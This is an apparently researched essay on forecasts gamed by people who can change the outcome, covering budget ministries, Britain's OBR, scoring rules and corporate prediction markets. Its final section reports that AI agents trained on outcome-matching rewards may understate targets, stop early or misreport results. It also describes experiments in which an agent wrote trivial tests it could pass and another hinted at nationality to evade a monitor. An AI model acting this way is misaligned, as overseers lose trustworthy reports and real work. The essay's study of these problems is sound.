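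Executives at a company that did switch would have fewer deadlines to meet and no reason to move a sale from April to March, but they could still move one from July to June. Kasznik found that some companies with annual forecasts adjusted their accounts, so a longer period doesn't remove the temptation. A longer period also gives outsiders fewer results in which to spot a reversal.

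## Finance ministries and independent budget forecasters

A finance ministry usually gains from a high forecast, whereas company executives often gain from a low one because investors react to the result. The ministry forecasts economic growth and tax revenue, bases a budget on those figures and then has to deliver it. If it forecasts strong growth, it can promise more spending or lower taxes without announcing a larger deficit. The government gets the credit at once, as promoters of public works do when a project is approved. The shortfall appears a year or more later, perhaps under another minister.

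Some governments have therefore made a separate body responsible for the forecast, much as a company can assign its sales forecast to people whose pay doesn't depend on sales.

### How a high growth forecast becomes a deficit

Jonung and Larch (2004), two economists at the European Commission, described in *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* how governments repeatedly used optimistic forecasts to make their budgets look better, then blamed the worse results on bad luck. These forecasts lead to larger deficits than planned because tax revenue falls roughly in line with the economy, while governments seldom cut spending mid-year.

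Suppose an economy produces €1,000 billion a year, and the government wants to tax and spend 45 percent of that. The ministry expects growth of 2 percent but publishes a forecast of 3 percent. It can then plan for an economy of €1,030 billion, spend €463.5 billion and show a balanced budget. The economy actually grows to €1,020 billion, so taxes bring in only €459 billion and the government has to borrow €4.5 billion. If the ministry plans three years ahead on 3 percent annual growth, gets 2 percent each year and never corrects its spending, the gap in the third year is about €14 billion, or 1.3 percent of GDP.

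In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, Frankel (2011) studied official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European. When growth was one percentage point lower than forecast, the budget balance was typically worse by about half a percent of GDP.

A high growth forecast can also make an existing deficit look less serious. Economists often adjust the deficit for the state of the economy, because a recession temporarily reduces tax revenue. They do this by estimating what the economy could produce in normal conditions, partly from growth forecasts. If those forecasts are too high, the economy seems further below normal than it is, and more of the deficit looks temporary.

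### How far official forecasts were out

Frankel found that official forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so the further ahead they looked.

| Average optimism | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, as a share of GDP | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Growth rate, in percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

American and British budget forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3 percent of GDP, which was about the size of the two countries' actual deficits. Both governments kept forecasting that their deficits would disappear, but the deficits persisted. In 2001 the White House forecast surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped persuade Congress to approve long-term tax cuts. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of $5 trillion.

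These figures don't prove that ministries were gaming, because officials may honestly expect a boom to last. Frankel adds that a budget forecast may really be a plan, which fails when politicians later give in to demands for more spending.

A better test is to compare a ministry with outsiders who forecast the same economy but have no budget to defend. Martin (2013), commenting on Jonung and Larch's paper, noted that the German government's growth forecasts were too high by 0.95 percentage points on average, compared with 0.24 points for the European Commission's. A 2005 study cited by Frankel found that Japan's official forecasts, made 16 months ahead, were too high by 0.7 points and significantly less accurate than private ones. But Martin thought Jonung and Larch had overstated the Commission's advantage outside Germany, and questioned why they had covered only four countries. The evidence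 on American revenue forecasts is also mixed and, according to *Fiscal forecast errors*, depends on whether researchers look at the federal government or the states.

Frankel found that forecasts were more optimistic among governments subject to the Stability and Growth Pact, the agreement that limits deficits in the euro area. The limit gives ministers another reason to forecast high, since raising the forecast is the least painful way to comply. Frankel also cites research by Brück and Stephan, who concluded that euro-area governments had manipulated their deficit forecasts before elections since the pact began. Honest optimism would not explain why the errors were linked to the timing of elections.

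The pattern is less consistent among individual countries. Earlier studies found that Britain and Sweden, which weren't trying to join the euro, tended to overestimate their deficits, but so did Finland, which joined.

### Ministries that forecast low

Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s. From 1994 to 2004 it overestimated them, perhaps because the government had committed to a balanced budget and wanted to reduce the risk of missing it. A finance minister in that position gains from a low revenue forecast, just as a manager gains from an easy budget. If the economy does as well as the ministry privately expects, the minister can announce a better result than forecast. A low forecast may also help the minister refuse colleagues who want more money.

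New Zealand and South Africa also forecast their budgets too low on average. In the United States, the White House budget office overestimated revenue from 1986 to 1993 and underestimated it from 1993 to 1999. A change of motive could explain the switch, but so could an unexpectedly strong economy in the later period.

Forecasting low protects the public finances better than forecasting high, but it still misleads the legislature. Members who vote on a budget with hidden slack may reject spending the country could afford, and the ministry gains more influence over how the surplus is used.

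### Chile's expert panels

Chile's government gets much of its revenue from copper, whose price can double or halve within a few years. Since 2000, it has based its budget target on the revenue it would collect if copper prices and the economy were at their long-run trends. Frankel explains in *A Solution to Overoptimistic Forecasts and Fiscal Procyclicality* that independent panels of experts, rather than ministers, estimate these trends.

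Suppose copper sells for $3 a pound, but the panel expects it to average $2 in the long run. The government can base its regular spending only on the revenue that a price of $2 would bring, and has to save the rest. A minister who could set the long-run estimate might raise it to $3 and spend all the revenue.

Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic on average, even in booms. The government ran surpluses between 2002 and 2007, which let it support the economy in the recession of 2008–09. Frankel credits the panels rather than the budget rule alone, because European governments also had a rule but kept control of their forecasts.

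One country is a small sample, and copper prices rose steeply during those years, which would have made almost any cautious forecaster look good. The panels may have removed the optimism, but Chile's one-year growth forecasts were still off, too low by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

### Who does what in Britain

Britain went further in 2010 and moved the whole official forecast from its finance ministry, the Treasury, to a new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2017) says the purpose is to reassure people that the forecast reflects professional judgement rather than "politically motivated wishful thinking".

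The three members of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee are responsible for its forecast. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heads the Treasury, decides tax and spending policy. The OBR estimates the effects of those policies on the economy and the public finances, and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal targets.

The OBR and the government exchange figures for months before a Budget. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) describes that year's process. On 20 July the OBR gave an incoming Chancellor its assessment of the economy and public finances. It then prepared a forecast that left out any new Budget policies, and completed the economic part on 8 September. During this work, it sent government departments its figures for variables such as wages, prices and unemployment, and the departments used them to forecast individual taxes and types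 of spending. OBR staff questioned the departments' officials about their methods and recent data. The final forecast included the policies in the 28 October Budget.

Britain has therefore separated responsibility for the forecast from responsibility for the budget. But the OBR still relies on departments for many of the detailed estimates, because they know most about their own taxes and programmes.

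### The OBR's own errors

The OBR has to assess the accuracy of its forecasts every year. Its 2025 assessment, quoted by MNI, a financial news service, found that its growth forecasts since 2010 had on average been 0.4 percentage points too low one year ahead, but 0.3 points too high two years ahead and 0.7 points too high five years ahead. Other forecasters made almost the same errors, averaging 0.5 points too low one year ahead and 0.6 points too high five years ahead.

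This makes political pressure an unlikely cause of most of the OBR's error. *The Missing Link*, from the British economic research institute NIESR, attributes the error to repeatedly expecting productivity growth to return to its old average, which it kept failing to do. The OBR's record is also a reason for caution about Frankel's figures, because it shows that forecasters with no budget to deliver can also be more optimistic about distant years than near ones. Without comparing a ministry's forecasts with those of outsiders, we can't tell how much of its error comes from its incentives.

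Independence also did not end optimistic borrowing forecasts. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Chancellors' responses to economic news*, borrowing has exceeded the median forecast in three-quarters of years since 1982–83, and forecasts made in the 2010s were among the most optimistic.

The OBR has also compared its forecasts with those the Treasury made in the 20 years before 2010. The OBR's average errors were larger at every horizon, because of the huge and unforeseeable effects of the pandemic. Yet the government told Parliament that the same study found the OBR's growth and borrowing forecasts typically more accurate. Both statements can be true if a few very large errors pulled up the average. But the two bodies were forecasting in different economic conditions, so neither statement is strong evidence of what independence achieved.

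Borrowing in 2024–25 shows how a change of policy can add to forecast error. In March 2024, the OBR expected the government to borrow £87 billion in the coming financial year, but it borrowed £152 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) finds that revenue was almost exactly as forecast, so nearly all of the gap came from higher spending. The OBR must base its forecasts on the government's stated policy, and a new government raised departmental spending that autumn. *Chart of the week* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, attributes £25 billion of the gap to later policy changes. The OBR puts the remaining £40 billion or so down largely to persistent inflation, higher interest rates and errors in forecasting other spending.

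### Fitting policy to the forecast

The Chancellor can't change the Office for Budget Responsibility's growth forecast, but can change the policies that go into the budget forecast. British fiscal targets apply to future years, so the government can meet them with plans it has not yet carried out.

Suppose a target requires debt to be falling in the third year of the forecast, and the Chancellor is £10 billion short of meeting it. The Chancellor promises to cut spending by £10 billion in that year. The OBR has to include the cut in its forecast, so the government meets the target. A year later, the target moves forward a year, and the Chancellor can cancel the promised cut, announce another for the new third year and meet the target again. Debt may never fall, even if the OBR's forecast of the economy is perfect. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework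 report published* (2026) criticised the current debt target for allowing this.

In *Five lessons from the OBR forecasts*, written for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, Boboc (2026) complained that each Budget puts off balancing the books by another year. Broken promises could produce that pattern, but so could repeated bad news about the economy. In *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, Larch, Malzubris and Busse found a similar problem in the EU, where some governments had used optimism about medium-term growth to postpone cuts or justify extra spending. EU supervisors still concentrate on the year ahead, so governments can easily revise their plans for later years.

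Chancellors can also aim to pass a target by a small margin, known in Britain as *headroom*. LBC's *Inflation to surge beyond forecasts as UK economy set for growth slowdown* (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, cut the headroom for 2029–30 from £26 billion to £15 billion in the October 2026 Budget. The IFS puts the average error in official borrowing forecasts over 40 years at 1.8 percent of GDP, equivalent to about £53 billion in 2024–25. A government with £15 billion of headroom is therefore not much more likely to meet its target than one forecast to miss it slightly.

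Healey's decisions also raised borrowing in the near term and reduced it later, according to a summary on the OBR's website, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (Hall-Strutt, 2026). The government may well carry out the later measures, but it gets credit for them in the forecast beforehand.

Small margins can also affect policy. When the OBR lowers its forecast, a Chancellor with little headroom may raise taxes or cut spending just to get back within the fiscal targets. NIESR argues that the OBR's repeated downgrades have pushed Chancellors towards tighter budgets in this way. The OBR still publishes two forecasts a year but now assesses the fiscal targets only once, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). This may help, because the Chancellor has fewer occasions to make such adjustments.

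### What the Treasury still controls

The Treasury sees early versions of the forecast that the public doesn't. This caused a dispute in November 2025, when the OBR disclosed in a letter that its forecast of 31 October had shown £4 billion of headroom. In a Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *OBR* (2025), a minister defended the government's account of the public finances by citing David Miles, a member of the OBR's committee, who had said that the £4 billion was not inconsistent with a very challenging position. Ministers had been able to describe the outlook for weeks before the public could check the figure.

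The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) accidentally published its November 2025 forecast early, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned. The Treasury recruits the members of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee has to approve them. The Treasury Committee confirmed Jonathan Haskel as the OBR's new chair in July 2026.

*The OBR*, the Resolution Foundation think tank's evidence to that committee, proposed separating the OBR's funding from the Treasury's and bringing forward publication of the forecast that excludes new policies. Outsiders could then see what the Chancellor knew before choosing the Budget's policies. The foundation also applied academic estimates to Britain's debt and calculated that having an independent fiscal body saves the government £37–55 billion a year in borrowing costs. That figure is hard to rely on because countries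 that set up such bodies may also be more careful with money, and lenders could be charging them less interest for that reason.

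## Paying for forecasts from people who can change the result

Independent forecasters usually know less than the people doing the work. Some companies have tried to use what their staff know by running a *prediction market*, where employees trade contracts on future results. A contract might pay $1 if a project meets its deadline and nothing if it doesn't. If it trades at 70 cents, the traders as a group think the project has roughly a 70 percent chance of finishing on time. An employee who thinks the chance is 90 percent expects to gain 20 cents by buying one.

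Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a staff meeting where the organisers of Google's internal prediction market, Prophit, stood beside co-founder Larry Page and announced the first quarter's winners. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) also names Hewlett-Packard and Yahoo among the early users of such markets. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* cites a survey of 2,609 entrepreneurs and employees in which 9 percent reported using prediction markets.

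The employees who know most about a deadline can often make the project miss it. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a software developer who bets on a delivery date and then speeds up or delays the work to win the bet.

### Paying for an honest probability

The problem is easiest to see with one forecaster and no market. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for probability forecasts that is highest on average when the forecaster states their true belief. Brier published a well-known one in 1950, for weather forecasts. In one version, the payment is 1 minus the squared error:

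payment = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a developer believes a project has a 70 percent chance of success. If she forecasts 0.7, she gets 0.91 if it succeeds and 0.51 if it fails, which averages 0.79. If she exaggerates and forecasts 0.9, she gets 0.99 or 0.19, which averages only 0.75.

In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *r*,

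average payment = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*p* − *r*)²

The last term is the penalty for a dishonest forecast, and it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. The middle term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the penalty for the uncertainty in the event, which a developer can change but a weather forecaster can't.

### Why ruining the project can pay

A developer who forecasts honestly expects a payment of 0.75 when her project has a 50 percent chance of success. She expects 0.91 if she works hard and raises the chance to 90 percent, but also if she neglects the project until the chance falls to 10 percent. Ruining the project therefore pays as well as improving it, and usually takes less work. It is also easier to make failure certain than to make success certain, and she receives the full payment of 1 for correctly forecasting a certain outcome.

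The worker can even lose money by improving a project. If its chance of success rises from 30 to 50 percent, her expected payment falls from 0.79 to 0.75. She gains only if she can get the chance above 70 percent.

Her forecasts are honest throughout. If she plans to neglect the project, she does best by forecasting a 10 percent chance of success. The company then gets an accurate warning of a failure that its payment encouraged.

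### Adding a bonus for success

The company can repair the rule by paying 1 for success, minus the squared error:

payment = outcome − (outcome − forecast)²

The payment for success doesn't depend on the forecast, so the developer still does best by forecasting honestly. Her average payment is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

| Chance of success | Expected pay: 1 minus squared error | Expected pay: 1 for success, minus squared error |
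|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the repaired rule, a developer who forecasts *r* gets 2*r* − *r*² if the project succeeds and −*r*² if it fails, so success pays her 2*r* more than failure. If she forecasts 0.9 and the project fails, she owes the company 0.81. The company can avoid this by adding a fixed sum to every payment, which doesn't change her incentives.

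The incentive is weak for a project in trouble. Raising the chance of success from 10 to 20 percent earns the developer only 0.03, compared with 0.17 for raising it from 80 to 90 percent. If the company pays 2 for success, these gains rise to 0.13 and 0.27.

### When a rule is safe

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a payment rule *principal-aligned* if it gives forecasters no reason to take actions that harm the principal on average. They worked out which proper scoring rules have this property. For one project that either succeeds or fails, the condition is that success pays at least as much as failure, whatever the forecast. Brier's rule pays more for failure whenever the forecast is below 50 percent. The smallest bonus for success that fixes this for all forecasts is 1.

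The Soviet formula of 1971 meets the same test, because each extra unit of output raised the bonus whether or not the plant had reached its target. But the formula could still pay a predictable plant more than one with higher average output. With the coefficients used earlier, a plant certain to make 118 units earns a bonus of 68. A plant equally likely to make 100 or 140 averages 120 units, but its average bonus is 64.

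An adviser who does none of the work can also steer a principal towards predictable results. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, knowing that the principal will follow the recommendation. Suppose a new product is equally likely to sell 0, 100, 200 or 300 units, while dropping it guarantees sales of 0. Under Brier's rule for several outcomes, the expert expects a score of 0.25 for recommending the product and 1 for recommending against it.

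Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment rule that never rewards bad advice can give the expert a positive incentive to report honestly the recommended action's average value to the principal, but not other details, such as the chance of one particular outcome. So if a tractor maker pays its adviser to estimate the risk of a serious gearbox shortage accurately, it also rewards the adviser for recommending a safe but inferior plan.

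Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the result. If the price rises with each share, the expert buys until the next one costs more than they think it is worth, so the number they buy reveals what they think the project is worth. The repaired rule for the developer works the same way. Forecasting 0.9 is equivalent to paying a total of 0.81 for 1.8 shares, each of which pays 1 on success.

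### The cost of paying many forecasters

The repair becomes expensive in a market. In one common design, each trader replaces the previous forecast, receives the new forecast's score and pays the old one's. The payments between traders cancel out, so if the market uses Brier's rule and starts at 50 percent, the company never pays more than 0.25 in total, however many people trade.

But a trader who moves the forecast from 90 to 10 percent gains 0.8 if the project fails and loses 0.8 if it succeeds, so she is 1.6 better off if it fails. For the largest possible move, from 100 percent to zero, the difference is 2. To remove every such temptation, the company has to promise each trader a bonus of 2 for success, which comes to 20 for ten traders and 200 for a hundred. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of any principal-aligned scheme grows in proportion to the number of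 forecasters.

A company could instead forbid bets against its own projects. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise conclude that experts shouldn't be able to profit when the principal's project goes badly. But pessimists could then only stay out of the market, which may leave the price too high. Limiting the size of bets would reduce the temptation to change the result in either direction, but might also stop people from revealing everything they know.

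Competition between forecasters can help when they influence events only through their advice. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* finds that scoring such experts against one another, so that one gains only what another loses, removes their incentive to steer the principal towards predictable actions. But someone who also does the work can still gain by secretly changing the result. Suppose two developers both think a project has a 50 percent chance of success, and the company pays each the other's Brier score minus their own (lower scores are better). If one secretly lowers the chance to 10 percent and forecasts that, she expects to win 0.16 from her colleague. She would expect to win the same amount by secretly raising the chance to 90 percent and forecasting that.

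### How traders might change the outcome

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, employees trade on whether a project will meet its deadline, and can also put effort into helping or hindering it. Optimists bet on success and then help the project, while pessimists bet against it and hinder it. Some of this effort cancels out and is wasted.

When an optimist and a pessimist bet on the same project, their efforts to change the result don't cancel out. Suppose the optimist thinks the project has a 50 percent chance of success and the pessimist thinks it has 10 percent. If the optimist doubles the odds of success, from 1:1 to 2:1, her estimate rises by 17 percentage points. If the pessimist halves the odds, his estimate falls by only 5 points. The optimist gains more from the same effort, so she tries harder. With two equally cautious traders, the net effect is to help projects whose market price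 is below 50 percent and hinder those priced above it. A company that opens such a market on a project that is going well may therefore make it slightly less likely to succeed.

Traders who together control an outcome can sometimes both profit without disagreeing about it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) describes a market that predicts the share of votes in favour, where two people can trade one after the other and then vote. Under Brier's rule, the first trader can raise the forecast from 50 to 75 percent. The second then raises it to 100 percent, both vote in favour, and both make a profit. They don't need an agreement, because 75 percent is the highest forecast at which the second trader does at least as well by cooperating as by voting the other way. The final forecast is exactly right, but an observer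 can learn almost nothing from it about what either trader knew beforehand. In one example, the first trader counts on this cooperation unless there is at least a 95 percent chance that the second will stay out of the market.

Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, reach a more reassuring result by assuming that employees gain or lose from hard work itself, apart from any market winnings. Two employees choose each week whether to work hard and then update their forecasts. Provided the net gain or loss from hard work stays within a certain range, they forecast truthfully and work as they would have done without the market, which means working hard only if it leaves them better off. But if hard work and loafing are equally attractive, they may loaf and misreport. This suggests keeping the bets small compared with employees' pay and career prospects.

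### What happened at Google and Ford

The evidence from real companies is mostly about accuracy. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company, Firm X, in *Corporate prediction markets*. The markets improved on experts' forecasts at all three, cutting the average squared error by up to 25 percent. This was encouraging because internal markets have few traders, who often have interests of their own, as Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) points out.

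Prediction market prices at Google were too optimistic, though such errors generally shrank over time. More experienced and more successful traders bet against these errors, and less skilled traders left.

Accurate prices don't rule out manipulation, since a trader who makes a bet come true also makes the forecast look good. The prices in Google's markets were too optimistic, which is weak evidence that its staff weren't doing this on a large scale. If employees who had bet on success could easily have made it happen, the optimistic prices would have been right more often. A better test would compare similar projects with and without a market, and check whether those with a market finished late more often. Ottaviani and Sørensen left measuring outcome manipulation to future research, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz's accuracy results don't settle the question.

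Public markets provide more direct evidence. *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds* (Bulusu, 2026) describes research on five-minute bitcoin contracts on Polymarket, a public prediction market. Researchers at Stanford University and Singapore Management University found unusual trading in bitcoin itself when these contracts settled, and concluded that traders were briefly moving its price to win their bets. A small push in the price can decide a five-minute contract, whereas a project that takes months gives colleagues more time to notice and repair any damage.

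### The Coinbase earnings call

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly earnings call by reading out the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3. According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), the words were part of an $84,000 market in which users of the platforms Polymarket and Kalshi had bet on which words people would say during the call.

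DL News quotes Armstrong as saying he wanted "to make sure we get those in before the end of the call". People who had bet that the words would be said thanked him online. Fortune (2025) ran a screenshot of a post mocking him, under the question "Is market manipulation funny?"

Armstrong could decide these bets in a few seconds with almost no effort. An executive who steers earnings towards a forecast has to adjust the accounts or change the business, and a developer who delays a project may have to explain the delay. A success bonus wouldn't have helped either, because Coinbase had no obvious reason to care whether its chief executive said "staking".

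Exchanges could ban insiders from betting, but that would solve only part of the problem. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, point out that securities markets allocate capital and finance businesses, whereas prediction markets benefit society mainly by producing information. An insider who bets on what they already know can make a price more informative, however unfair that is to other bettors, but one who changes the result to suit a bet adds nothing useful. An executive can also decide other people's bets without placing any, so a ban on insider betting would not by itself prevent another call like Coinbase's. Exchanges could also refuse to offer bets on anything one person can settle at will.

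### Effort, information and the right outcome

Even where success is clearly better than failure, a success bonus doesn't guarantee hard work. Suppose the company pays the developer on the scale used earlier, with each point worth $1,000. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 90 percent earns her $560 on average. If she would have to give up weekends she values at more than that, she will leave the chance at 50 percent and honestly forecast 50 percent. The company can pay more per point but, as with the Soviet coefficients, it would have to pay her the full value of success to get every worthwhile effort.

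Finding out the true chance also takes work. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) models a forecaster who has to pay for information, at a cost the principal doesn't know. Suppose the developer thinks the chance is 50 percent but could run tests that would tell her for certain whether the project will succeed. Under Brier's rule, the tests would raise her expected payment from 0.75 to 1. With the success bonus, they would raise it from 0.25 to 0.5. The gain is 0.25 in both cases, so the bonus doesn't change her incentive to investigate. If the tests cost her more than 0.25, she will skip them and report her guess of 50 percent.

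The company also has to know which outcomes it wants. If it counts any on-time delivery as success, the developer may deliver broken software on time, much as officials in Cheliabinsk met their housing plan with flats that had no plaster or heating. Shi and colleagues also found a similar rise in cost with the number of forecasters when the principal's preferences are uncertain.

Finally, a forecaster may care about what the company does with the forecast. A manager whose project will be cancelled after a pessimistic forecast has a reason to give an optimistic one. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows how a company can adjust the payment to cancel out such an interest, but only if it knows how large the interest is. If the company thinks that keeping the project is worth $10,000 to the manager, it can pay $10,000 less when the project continues. If keeping it is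 actually worth $15,000, the manager still gains $5,000 when the project continues, and so still has a reason to exaggerate its chances.

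## AI agents rewarded when outcomes match their recommendations

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a slow program. The agent recommends a change and predicts how much faster the program will run. It then rewrites the code, and a grader measures the running time. If the agent earns a high reward whenever the measured gain is close to its prediction, it is being rewarded for accuracy, like the worker who could make 120 units.

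In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt with a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the request to the final reward.

When the agent only advises and somebody else acts, the agent has less control over the result, but its advice can still determine which result there is to score. If a farmer plants whatever the agent recommends, nobody finds out what the other crops would have earned. Della Penna notes that ordinary scoring rules fail in this case. The farmer could avoid the problem by occasionally choosing at random, so that every crop has some chance of being planted. She could also score the advice against an outside fact that it can't affect. For example, she could use the season's rainfall to work out what the recommended crop would have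 earned, whether or not she planted it. The company with the slow program has no such outside fact, because the running time depends on the agent's own work.

### What the human cases predict

If agents respond to this reward as workers responded to theirs, six kinds of behaviour should appear.

An agent rewarded when outcomes match its recommendations does best to recommend less than it can achieve. If it expects to make a program about 30 percent faster, it does better to promise 10 percent, which it can almost always deliver. There is strong evidence that people understate what they can achieve in this way. Participants in budgeting experiments padded their budgets less than would have earned them the most, perhaps out of honesty or embarrassment, but training may not give an agent either.

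An agent rewarded for accurately predicting a 10 percent speedup has an incentive to stop once the program is 10 percent faster, even if an obvious improvement remains. Drug salespeople who reached their quota before the last month of the quarter also slowed down. This is good evidence from a real workplace, although few territories reached their quota that early. The effect on an agent may be larger, because the salespeople gained nothing from selling more, whereas the agent would lose reward by exceeding its prediction.

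An agent can also improve its current results by making later ones worse. It might reuse stored answers instead of computing new ones, which makes the program fast on the day of the test but wrong a month later. The evidence from the tank factory in Cheliabinsk and the drug company's sales figures shows people moving results across a deadline. This evidence is also strong, but only for work that is easy to shift in time. The study of office equipment sales found no sign of such shifting.

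The grader measures only speed, so the agent will probably neglect other qualities, such as whether anyone else can read the code. Salespeople on commission at the drug company visited doctors less, according to their own reports. The unfinished Soviet flats and the projects that executives said they would delay also support this prediction.

If nobody checks the result, the agent can be expected to report the one it promised, whatever actually happened. The Soviet trials and the students' false claims in the word game leave little doubt that people do this. It is much harder to say how often, because successful lies go unrecorded.

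The last prediction is that the agent will hold back, as Roy's machinists did, but only if a good result raises its next target. This is the least certain of the six predictions. Most laboratory experiments found this ratchet effect, but the survey of senior managers found evidence against it.

### An agent without wages or fatigue

Workers game a target for money or an easier day, and it isn't obvious that an AI agent cares about either. But training makes rewarded behaviour more common whether or not anything in the model resembles a motive, so an agent will learn to make modest recommendations if they score well.

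The agent also has to try promising something other than its best estimate before training can reinforce doing so. If it always promises its best estimate, the training software can never compare a promise of 30 percent with a promise of 10 percent. A salesperson could work out the better strategy on the first day by reading the bonus plan. An agent that reasons about its instructions might do the same, but a simpler one would have to find it by chance.

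Offering an AI agent a benefit in conversation doesn't seem to motivate it the way pay motivates a worker. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), language models acted as auditors and received messages pressing them to change an estimate. Adding a hint of a career or employment benefit never made them give way more. Compared with a neutral addition of the same length, it made them more likely to escalate the matter in 11 of 12 settings. Part of their resistance may have come from praise in the messages, since a neutral sentence praising the audit work also made models give way less. The models received these hints after training had finished, so the result is weak evidence about how a reward during training would affect them.

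An AI agent may not tire as a worker does, but it can still have reason to forecast low. The worker in the 120-unit example had two reasons to do so, the effort of production and uncertainty about the result. An agent still faces the uncertainty, which in that example was enough on its own to make the low forecast pay better. Developers sometimes also add a penalty for effort. In *MONA*, for example, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) slightly reduced a coding agent's reward when it wrote long code.

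The comparison between workers and AI agents is weakest for the ratchet effect, in which good results lead to higher targets. In Weitzman's model, the less workers care about the future, the less those higher targets reduce the value of a bonus to them. If training counts only the reward from the current episode, target increases between episodes don't reduce the bonus's value to the agent, however fast they happen, so training gives it no reason to hold back. The incentive to hold back returns if a single episode contains several rounds of targets, as it might for an agent that runs a simulated shop for a year.

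### Judging advice after the purchase

Liang and colleagues tested an adviser whose ratings depended on results. They trained shopping chatbots from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model played the customers and simulated what happened after each purchase. Only the chatbot had access to every feature of the three products on offer. For each task, the larger model compared about 11,000 pairs of conversations and picked the better one in each pair. In the standard version, it judged straight after the customer's decision. In the hindsight version, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer wanted.

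The researchers then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used one chatbot and ten used the other. The researchers scored each person's benefit as −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
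| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, so a principal who read only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

Hindsight stopped the overpromising here, but it might have encouraged excessive caution instead. A chatbot that told everybody to buy nothing would never disappoint them, but its average benefit would be zero, so a score of 0.43 rules out that extreme. Milder caution would be harder to detect, because people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so they couldn't tell whether they had missed a good product.

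Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight works even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the simulation's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. That protection is weaker for an agent that also does the work, because a simulation of its results has to include its actions, and the agent can choose actions that look good in the simulation.

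### Writing an easy test and passing it

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to having one worker both forecast and deliver. They gave a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash a programming problem in plain language. The agent first wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the output that correct code should produce. Another model scored these tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote the code, and its second reward depended on how many of its own tests the code passed, so the tests were in effect a target it set for itself.

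Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the second reward also reinforced what the agent had done in the first step. The agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, and then to write code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward rose, while its score on a separate set of good tests stayed low. The same happened across ten training runs. This is the clearest demonstration so far of an agent learning to set an easy target and do only enough to meet it.

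The researchers' alternative uses the same scores but trains each step only on its own score. A step that writes a test therefore gets no extra reward for making the test easier for the code to pass. The researchers call the first score *approval* because an overseer bases it on how useful the step looks in advance, not on its results. The agent's measured reward was lower than under ordinary training, but its code did better on the separate tests.

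The experiment was small and somewhat artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer at the start to leave room for improvement. They think this affected what it tried during training. Even with approval, the agent could still cheat by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, since that takes only a single step.

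Farquhar and colleagues disagree with the use of hindsight because of results from a second task. The agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used the new version to accept or reject the loan. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. A monitor read everything the agent wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Training with approval prevented this, but the agent began hinting again when the researchers based the approval on outcomes, by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision.

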